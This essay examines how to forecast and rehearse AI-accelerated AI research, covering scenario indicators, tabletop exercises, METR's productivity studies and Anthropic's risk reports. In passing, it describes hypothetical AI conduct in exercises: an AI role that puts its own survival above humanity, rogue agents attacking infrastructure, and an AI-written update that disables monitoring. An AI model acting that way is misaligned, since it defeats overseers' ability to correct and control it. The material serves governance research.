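Readers can test a scenario before its final date if its writers say where the story could branch and what they expect to see on each branch by a given date. CFG's threefold speed-up of AI research is one such branch point. CFG used the best score on RE-Bench as a yearly indicator, starting from 0.75 in 2024. The Take-off scenario put this score at 1.21 by the end of 2025. In the gradual scenarios, it rose by only about 0.05 to 0.1 at a time, which implies roughly 0.8 to 0.85 by the end of 2025. The actual score was 1.13, though it covered only five of the seven tasks.

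Suppose a planner had given the threefold speed-up a 40% chance. The planner also thought that a score above 1.1 had an 80% chance if AI research was heading for that speed-up and a 20% chance if it was not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the speed-up after seeing the score is:

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%

If the planner had thought such a score 60% likely even without the speed-up, the probability of the speed-up would have risen only to 47%, because a score that is likely either way is weak evidence for it.

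No RE-Bench result could settle this branch, because the benchmark tests short, self-contained tasks, while the branch concerns the whole research process. The share of the work that AI has not accelerated is a more direct indicator. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*) times as fast. To reach a factor of three, AI would have to do about three-quarters of the work ten times as fast. If human decisions, human review and waiting for experiments still take up more than a third of the original time, no improvement in coding can produce a threefold speed-up. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck as AI writes more of the code.

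Research judgement would make another good indicator. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models for a better one. Its best model suggested a better step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A scenario writer could predict that the 20% figure will reach 50% by the end of 2027 if research is heading for a threefold speed-up, and stay below 30% if it is not.

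A poor indicator can make a prediction look wrong even when it is broadly right. The biggest miss in the August grading of AI 2027 was about public attention to AI. Lifland and colleagues think this attention has grown considerably, but that the survey they chose to measure it does not show the growth.

Writers also need a rule for when to abandon a path. Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed scenario, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and then speed up or slow down the forecast. It allows that events may have gone in an entirely different direction, but sets no threshold for deciding that they have. Without one, a writer can respond to every miss by lowering the pace and never have to abandon the path. For the threefold branch, the writer could commit in advance to dropping the fast path if people and experiments still account for more than half of the original research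 time at the end of 2027.

Someone must also be able to check whether a prediction came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected Anthropic's prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027, but warned that it could take longer to judge from public evidence if companies are slow to release their most powerful systems. The same delay would affect any indicator of automated research that only the companies can measure, so a scenario should specify who will report the figure and when.

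## Tabletop exercises and what they can show

As a written scenario, AI 2027 has to specify how a government would respond to automated AI research. In a tabletop exercise, the players choose the response, and they may do something the scenario's writers never considered.

### How an exercise works

Organisers give each player or team a role and describe an opening situation. Each turn, the players talk, negotiate and choose what to do. Between turns, facilitators announce the consequences and introduce new information, such as an intelligence report or a leaked memo.

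Suppose the government orders a company to stop training a model, and the company secretly carries on. Someone has to decide whether the government finds out. A facilitator can use their own judgement, follow a fixed rule, or set the odds and roll dice. Some organisers leave these decisions to a separate group, called a white cell, so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of bias.

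The exercise ends with a debriefing, in which players explain their choices and say what they would do differently. Some organisers also ask what anyone could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis.

### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game grew out of a role-play that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge tried in 2017. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions, including an educational board game.

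Four teams play two governments and two technology companies racing to build "radically transformative AI", which is roughly AGI. Each turn covers about two years. A team can take two policy actions of any kind and divides its research capacity among projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances depend on which. Teams commit to their choices without seeing the others', and can keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once, using each team's budget and its scores for hard, soft and cyber power. If a team builds radically transformative AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

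Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events. Treaties to slow down or share development were rare and fragile. When teams signed one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. No team delayed deploying a finished system because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so. Some teams paused development earlier, which often led to better endings.

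The rules may have encouraged the teams' striking refusal to delay. Radically transformative AI often arrived on the final turn, so a team that waited would have had no later turn in which to use it, whereas a real company could wait a month and still launch.

Other lessons also partly reflect the design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and in most games governments fell behind. The games showed that players failed to act early, but the lag that followed was built into the rules. Similarly, players portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and over the years the facilitators grew more accepting of China "winning" the race. But 28 of the 35 in-person games took place in Britain or the United States and none took place in China, so the pattern is better evidence of how Western players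 imagine China than of what China would do.

The lessons also depend heavily on the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game and write the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so when they say that something "usually" happened, they are giving an impression rather than a count.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the group has run its own exercise more than 30 times. It takes about four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

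The exercise starts at the point in the AI 2027 scenario, April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it was the last point where the scenario felt close to a robust prediction, and the group expected governments to consider extreme measures only afterwards. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, uses a version that starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Its roles include the company's leadership and safety team, the US government, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

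In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. The other players in the group of about a dozen included a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. A dice roll determined the AI's values. It was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. Its capabilities, including its ability to train better AI systems, grew every round at the pace forecast in AI 2027.

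Adler points out that a human player cannot think of the plans that a superintelligence would. This could make the AI seem easier to defeat than it would be. Facilitators might also overcorrect by letting a mediocre plan succeed because a superintelligence would have had a better one.

Most runs end with superintelligence. All include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The exercise takes its pace of AI progress from AI 2027, so the number of runs that reach superintelligence is little evidence of whether that pace is realistic. The exercise and the scenario are also not independent evidence for each other, because the group used earlier exercises to write the scenario and now uses the scenario to set up the exercise.

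### RAND's simulated cabinet

RAND, a US research organisation, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. An exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation and involves 10 to 16 people. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and specialists brief the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The exercise has two turns, and RAND writes both in advance, so the players' first decisions do not affect what happens next. This makes groups easier to compare, but players never face the consequences of a bad choice.

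*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

Players in every run found that their best response depended on who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI, and they thought it would be very difficult to do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems, but did not know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off selectively.

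RAND's other scenarios gave similar groups different decisions to make. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of Two Moonshots, which begins with a $200 billion Chinese programme to build AGI within a year. A leading US company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players struggled to judge whether the technical claims were true and how much time they had to act. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten Viral Uplift exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

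In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used RAND's method in exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the model's risks.

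### Which exercises include automated research

The exercises differ in how much they can reveal about recursive self-improvement, because most of them start after the important research has already happened.

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project | RAND's Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | 8 to 12 players | 8 to 14 players | 10 to 16 players |
| Length | About 4½ hours on average | About 4 hours | 2 hours |
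| Who decides what happens next | Players, facilitator and dice | Players, facilitator and dice | RAND, in advance |
| Automated AI research | A simple feedback loop | The main driver of events, at a pace taken from a forecast | Not modelled |

In Intelligence Rising, companies can choose projects that increase their research capacity, which helps them finish further projects. This resembles the feedback loop in recursive self-improvement, but the technology tree fixes what there is to discover, so the game cannot show whether diminishing returns would stop the loop. The designers made AI progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to convince players that it might come sooner than expected. They later found that the faster pace was closer to reality than their estimates.

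The AI Futures exercise gives players the most direct experience of automated research. They see AI systems build better ones, and they have to react within a few simulated months. RAND's players face a rogue agent, a virus or a claim of AGI, and the exercise depends little on how AI reached that point. Their decisions may still be relevant to automated research, because a government that cannot verify a claim of AGI would probably also struggle to verify a claim that research had become self-sustaining.

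### What an exercise can reveal

Exercises are good at exposing missing authority, information and plans, and a single exercise can be enough. If a minister orders a company to stop a training run and nobody in the room can say which law allows it, the organisers have found a problem worth investigating, however unlikely the scenario is.

When players say that no plan exists, the claim still needs checking, because they may simply not have heard of one. Of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials, and one run had a single official and nine junior analysts. If an analyst hasn't heard of a shutdown plan, that is weak evidence that none exists. But if a serving official who would have to carry out the plan hasn't heard of it, that is a serious problem even if the plan exists.

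Exercises can also change how players think. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw large changes in some players' beliefs about AI, but they describe these as facilitators' impressions and planned a separate evaluation with surveys and interviews. The new beliefs may not be more accurate. In Tetlock's experiments, imagining a future inflated the probability people assigned to it, and playing through one could do the same.

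### Why the results are not probabilities

If a war over Taiwan breaks out in three of ten runs of an exercise, that doesn't mean an intelligence explosion has a 30% chance of causing one. The designers may have started the scenario with the two countries already close to conflict, or the facilitator may have ruled that a blockade led to shooting when another facilitator would have let it end peacefully.

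Using dice to decide outcomes does not solve this problem, because the results still reflect the odds the organisers chose. If a facilitator decides that an attempt to steal a model succeeds on a roll of five or six, about a third of attempts will succeed over a thousand runs.

Players are also not the people they portray. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. And there are few runs to learn from, so even a unanimous result can be weak evidence of a general pattern. If only 47% of groups would make a particular choice, all four groups in a series would still make it about 5% of the time. With ten groups, the same would be true if 74% would make that choice.

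News reports can still present an exercise as a forecast. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises the media for treating such scenarios as evidence of the threat. The rehearsal is not such evidence, though company leaders may have good reasons to worry.

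### What repeated runs and control groups would add

Supporters of exercises can reply that these are faults of particular studies and that better designs would correct some of them. Organisers could repeat an exercise many times, change one premise at a time and compare the results. RAND plans a similar comparison for Robot Insurgency, in which some future players will be able to identify the attacker quickly. If those players make better decisions, that would be a reason to invest in this ability.

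The comparison needs control groups that play without the change, and organisers should assign groups to the two versions at random. It also needs far more runs than anyone has carried out. Suppose 30% of groups slow down AI research in time when they have only the company's figures, and 60% do so when they also have independent measurements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need about 42 groups of each kind, or 84 exercises. That is almost twice as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years. Twelve players in one room count as one observation because they influence one another.

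A decision game needs less time and fewer people than a full exercise. Participants read a situation, choose a response and explain it, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say takes an hour or two and works well online. If each person decides alone, a study that would have needed 84 groups could use 84 people instead. Decision games would not show how a board argues or who gives way to whom, so organisers could use them to find the premises that matter most and run full exercises only on those.

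Language models could also replace some of the players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes a project by the CIA and the technology investor In-Q-Tel in which people play open-ended war games with or against simulated characters. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute, reports that NATO defence attachés played a game about an Arctic crisis in November 2025 that tested whether an AI could credibly play a hostile state. AI players would make it practical to run a game thousands of times, but runs of the same model would share most of their errors, as with AI forecasters.

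Forecasts collected before and after an exercise can show how playing it changes people's beliefs. Suppose players' average probability that a company would slow down voluntarily falls from 40% to 15%, while the average in a control group that only reads the scenario falls from 40% to 30%. Reading then accounts for 10 points of the players' fall, and playing for the other 15. To test whether the players learned anything accurate, organisers could ask both groups to predict what the next set of players will do, and score the predictions a week later.

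With enough runs, tabletop exercises can produce probabilities, but only of how similar players would behave in the same exercise. The results better indicate how leaders would behave if the leaders themselves take part, using the rules and powers they really have.

### A fire drill for an intelligence explosion

In May, Anthropic (2026) asked in its Anthropic Institute's research agenda how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, using an exercise that "actually tests the decision-making of lab leadership, boards, and governments". It also asked how to measure the speed of AI research, where anyone could intervene to slow an explosion, and whether companies or governments should hold that power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* took the question as a sign that the company does not think the problem is decades away, but also called the agenda "a positioning play".

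None of the exercises described so far is such a drill. RAND's players represent the government but not the companies. In the other two families of exercises, people usually play roles other than their own. The rehearsals that Axios reported in October involve real company leaders, but according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), they concern how the public and Washington might turn on the companies after a disaster.

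A fire drill also depends on knowing the correct response in advance. People know which exit to use, and an observer can time how long they take. But no one has agreed on what a company should do when its research suddenly accelerates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a distinction between games that explore a problem, games that look for new options and games that judge players against a standard. A drill is the last kind, so leaders would need to run an exploratory exercise and write a plan before they could test it with a drill.

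### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. It assumes that the company and the government have already written a plan.

The company's chief executive sits in one room with its heads of research, safety and security and the engineer who runs its computing cluster. Three board members sit in a second room. The senior official responsible for AI, a national security official and a government lawyer sit in a third. Everyone plays their own job and can contact the other rooms only through the channels they would really use. To use a power, a player must name the law, contract or company rule that grants it.

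A white cell of three people from an outside organisation plays rival companies, foreign governments and the press. No one has to imitate a superintelligence, because the white cell represents the AI only through the data that the company's monitoring would show.

| Turn | New information | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Internal figures put AI progress at three times last year's rate. Two teams disagree about whether a faulty benchmark explains it. | Who tells the board and the government, and when |
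| Day 15 | The figure reaches five times. A new model, designed mostly by AI, will finish training in six days, before the safety team can complete its tests. The chief executive is unreachable for 12 hours. | Who can stop the training run |
| Day 19 | A newspaper reveals the acceleration. Engineers find that an AI-written update disabled part of the monitoring, and cannot tell whether it was an accident. | Whether the government can order a pause, and when work may resume |

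The white cell also prepares for a company that stops early. The later figures then come from a rival, and the players have to decide whether to resume. Writing these branches in advance keeps the facilitators from rewarding the choice they prefer.

In some drills, the acceleration is a false alarm caused by the faulty benchmark. A check that takes three simulated days would reveal this, but only if someone asks for it. Without false alarms, players could pass every drill by always stopping. If groups halt the run in eight of ten real accelerations and seven of ten false ones, they are barely using the evidence.

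A note-taker in each room keeps a decision log, recording the time of each decision, who made it, what authority they cited and what information they wanted but could not get. One entry might record that on day 15 the head of safety ordered the run to stop, the head of research replied that only the chief executive could do so, and training continued for nine hours. Before each discussion, players privately write down how likely they think it is that the acceleration is real. Comparing these estimates with the log shows whether someone had doubts and kept quiet.

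The organisers fix the measures before the first turn:

| Measure | Standard |
|---|---|
| Time from the first warning to telling the board | No more than 24 simulated hours |
| Knowledge of who can stop the run | Every player, asked separately, names the same person and the same deputy |
| Technical ability to stop | The engineer halts a harmless test job on the real cluster within an hour |
| Legal authority | Independent lawyers later confirm every power that players used |
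| Use of evidence | Across runs, groups stop much more often for real accelerations than for false alarms |

Only the last measure needs many runs, which several companies could share, while the others can expose a fault on the first run. Part of the drill could be unannounced. For example, an organiser could phone the board members one evening and time how long it takes to get enough of them on the line for a valid vote.

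A good result in the drill would be weak evidence that the company would act well in a real acceleration. The players know that stopping has no real consequences in the drill, while in reality it could cost billions of dollars and lose the company its lead. They may also be more cautious because officials are watching. A failure is more informative, because leaders who can't work out who may stop a training run in a calm drill, with the documents in front of them, are unlikely to manage it in a crisis.

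## Judging how much AI already speeds up AI research

The illustrative drill opens with a dispute over whether AI progress has really tripled. Real forecasters face the same problem, because a forecast of how fast AI research will go has to start from an estimate of how fast it is going now. Much of the evidence comes from asking researchers about their own uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise their speed or output. Someone with an uplift of 2 does twice as much in the same time. People can misjudge their uplift badly, and in one well-known case they were wrong even about whether AI tools sped them up or slowed them down.

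### The trial that measured a slowdown

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers and outside experts expected AI to speed up the work. According to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, AI increased the time tasks took by about 20% on average, yet the developers believed it had reduced the time by about 20%.

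The trial no longer shows what AI can do, because the developers used models from early 2025. Kwa also attributes part of the result to the developers' inexperience with AI. The trial is still useful as a rare test of self-reports. METR knows of no other field experiment that measured people's productivity and also surveyed the same people about it. Nobody knows whether people still overestimate their uplift by as much now that AI does far more of the work.

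METR (2026) found a different problem in its follow-up trial. The most active users of AI often did not take part, and developers often held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. This was probably mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Suppose AI halves the time needed for ten tasks and makes no difference to ten others, an average saving of 25%. If developers hold back five of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show a saving of only 17%.

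METR therefore thinks its new estimate is probably a lower bound. In its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer reliably measure by how much.

### A survey of 349 technical workers

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who would refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. Half regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

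METR asked separately about speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one day that would have taken five days by hand. The researcher did that task five times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth no more to the project than an ordinary day's work, AI has added no value. METR considers value the better guide to how much a person contributes to AI research, and suspects that people asked about productivity usually think of speed. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed but a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

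These estimates are doubtful partly because they varied with the wording of the question. One question asked how long it would have taken to deliver last month's value without AI, and another asked what fraction of that value would have been possible that month without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but in practice the answers were noticeably inconsistent.

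METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their answers more accurate, or they may have overcorrected for it. METR also examined the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

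Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's trial found a slowdown at around that time. Both results could be right, because the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work. But respondents may also have projected their present experience of AI onto the past.

The respondents forecast a gain of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey them again to see how well their forecasts match their later reports, though both could be too high. It also advises AI companies to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of someone's work more objectively than that person does.

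### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used a much smaller survey to support a safety claim. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it was too weak to be dangerous. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees instead.

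METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company collected those opinions. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people would have given the same answers whether they each put the chance at 1% or 45%.

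The survey's wording also favored answers that ruled the capability out. Employees read in the introduction that their answers were a main input to deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. The label on the table containing the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Even so, five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not question the other eleven in the same way. Following up only on worrying answers would correct people who overrated the model because they misread the question, but not people who underrated it for the same reason. METR rated this a minor issue because it saw no sign of strong pressure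 on the five, although it had read only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and left the point out of an updated review.

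Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument, because progress could become much faster without the full automation that Anthropic was trying to rule out. This could happen if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR suggested also tracking signs of acceleration, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency. For future surveys, it recommended neutral wording, more participants and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

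METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model having automated any dangerous field of research. That evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but much of it appeared only after release, and a company can't use that part for decisions it has to make before release.

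### From lines of code to research speed

Output records avoid some of the problems of self-reports. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies, using a model with which some colleagues at METR disagree. It treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does:

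Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work and β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one-half and AI helps only with code, producing eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that changing how easily code could substitute for other work in the model had little effect on this result.

Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift changes more if the new code is less useful than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes code at Anthropic 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. The estimated uplift then falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write code they wouldn't have bothered with before,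 such as a tool for displaying how a project's tasks depend on one another.

Even a correct estimate of how much more AI helps researchers get done would overstate how much it speeds up AI progress, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is the researchers' labour and K is computing power. With the same computing power, researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would make progress only about 1.8 times as fast. To double the speed, they would have to get about 3.5 times as much done.

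This may explain why Anthropic could state in April 2026 that AI was still "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, while its engineers felt four times as productive. By the same formula, a true fourfold gain in their productivity would have raised the overall pace by a factor of 2.1. That still conflicts with Anthropic's statement, but much less than a fourfold increase in the overall pace would.

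### Just below a factor of two

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold in the July 2026 version when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation also has to be a plausible cause, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

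Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence than in February. The company's best task-based tests had saturated.

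In the private version, Anthropic was less certain about the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

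The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research anywhere near that precisely. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly reported the central estimate, but it made the company sound safely below a threshold it might already have crossed.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning should come before the danger. METR's review of the February report had objected mainly to the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion, whereas its review of the August report also questioned which side of the threshold the company was on.

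### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November, with its assessment of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which occupied the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

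The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast new models' scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without the newest of these models, outsiders could argue that one unusually good model had caused a single jump and the pace had not otherwise changed.

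| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main result. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed produce estimates from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

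The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later increase. Other companies may also tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them less informative. In either case, the index is based on tasks that are easy to grade, so it cannot show whether AI has improved as fast at work without clear answers, such as choosing which experiment to run next.

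### From a measured trend to a judgement

METR's headline estimate is about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 to 3 times is also plausible. The estimate is a judgement based on more than the index, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. Most but not all of the team agreed with it.

The team had less evidence about the cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but could now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

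The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, close to the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project used in its November update. If the pace has risen only to 1.3 times the old rate, the same 80% implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast.

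Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal emoji polls on the messaging service Slack, they said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. By Greenblatt's formula, a true 12-fold gain in labour would make research almost four times as fast with the same computing power, about twice METR's estimate. Staff may have overestimated their speed, or they may have spent much of the saved time on less valuable work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

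Earlier self-reports were also high. On the forum LessWrong, wunan noted that heavy users of AI at Anthropic had reported a median speed-up of 2 times from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, with a mean above 3. The rise to 12 suggests that AI became more useful, but differences between the polls could explain some of the increase.

Evaluators can also find what they expect to find. This is somewhat less worrying here because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz, who had expected faster progress, thought their surprise showed that their earlier estimates were wrong.

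### The redacted evidence

Readers can check the public benchmark analysis but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the redactions forced readers to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

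Anthropic also controlled what METR saw, because it could refuse individual requests. METR still received more access than it had expected, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews instead.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors, but it could also strengthen calls to slow the company down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

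Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the coming year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. This is the most serious gap for forecasters, because outsiders cannot tell how carefully METR could rule out, for example, a shortage of computing power for experiments. Such a shortage is one of the main reasons to expect the feedback loop to slow down.

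A forecaster can still use METR's estimate, provided the forecast covers the estimate's whole range. Suppose an advance would have taken three years at Anthropic's earlier pace. It would take about 28 months at 1.3 times that pace, 18 months at twice the pace and 12 months at three times. These figures assume that the pace stays constant, so the 16 months between the earliest and latest dates come entirely from uncertainty about the current pace.

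## What to check and disclose before publishing

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust much of METR's judgement without being able to check it. Most studies of automated AI research involve fewer secrets, and their organisers choose how much to disclose about their questions, panels and calculations. People in nuclear safety, food safety, opinion polling and military wargaming have faced this choice for longer, and AI researchers can borrow from their rules.

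### What other fields require

*Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) sets out a method that European and US authorities had used to study the consequences of nuclear accidents. The method rests on four principles. Accountability means competent reviewers can see all the data, including who gave which answer, and can reproduce the results. Empirical control means testing experts' numbers against facts. Neutrality, as Cooke and Goossens explain elsewhere, means the method encourages experts to state their true opinions. Fairness means nobody judges the experts before processing their answers.

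A badly chosen prize can violate neutrality by rewarding experts for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an expert believes the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prize is proportional to the probability the expert stated for the outcome that occurs. Reporting those beliefs honestly earns an average of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, of the maximum prize, while claiming to be certain of slow progress earns an average of 0.6.

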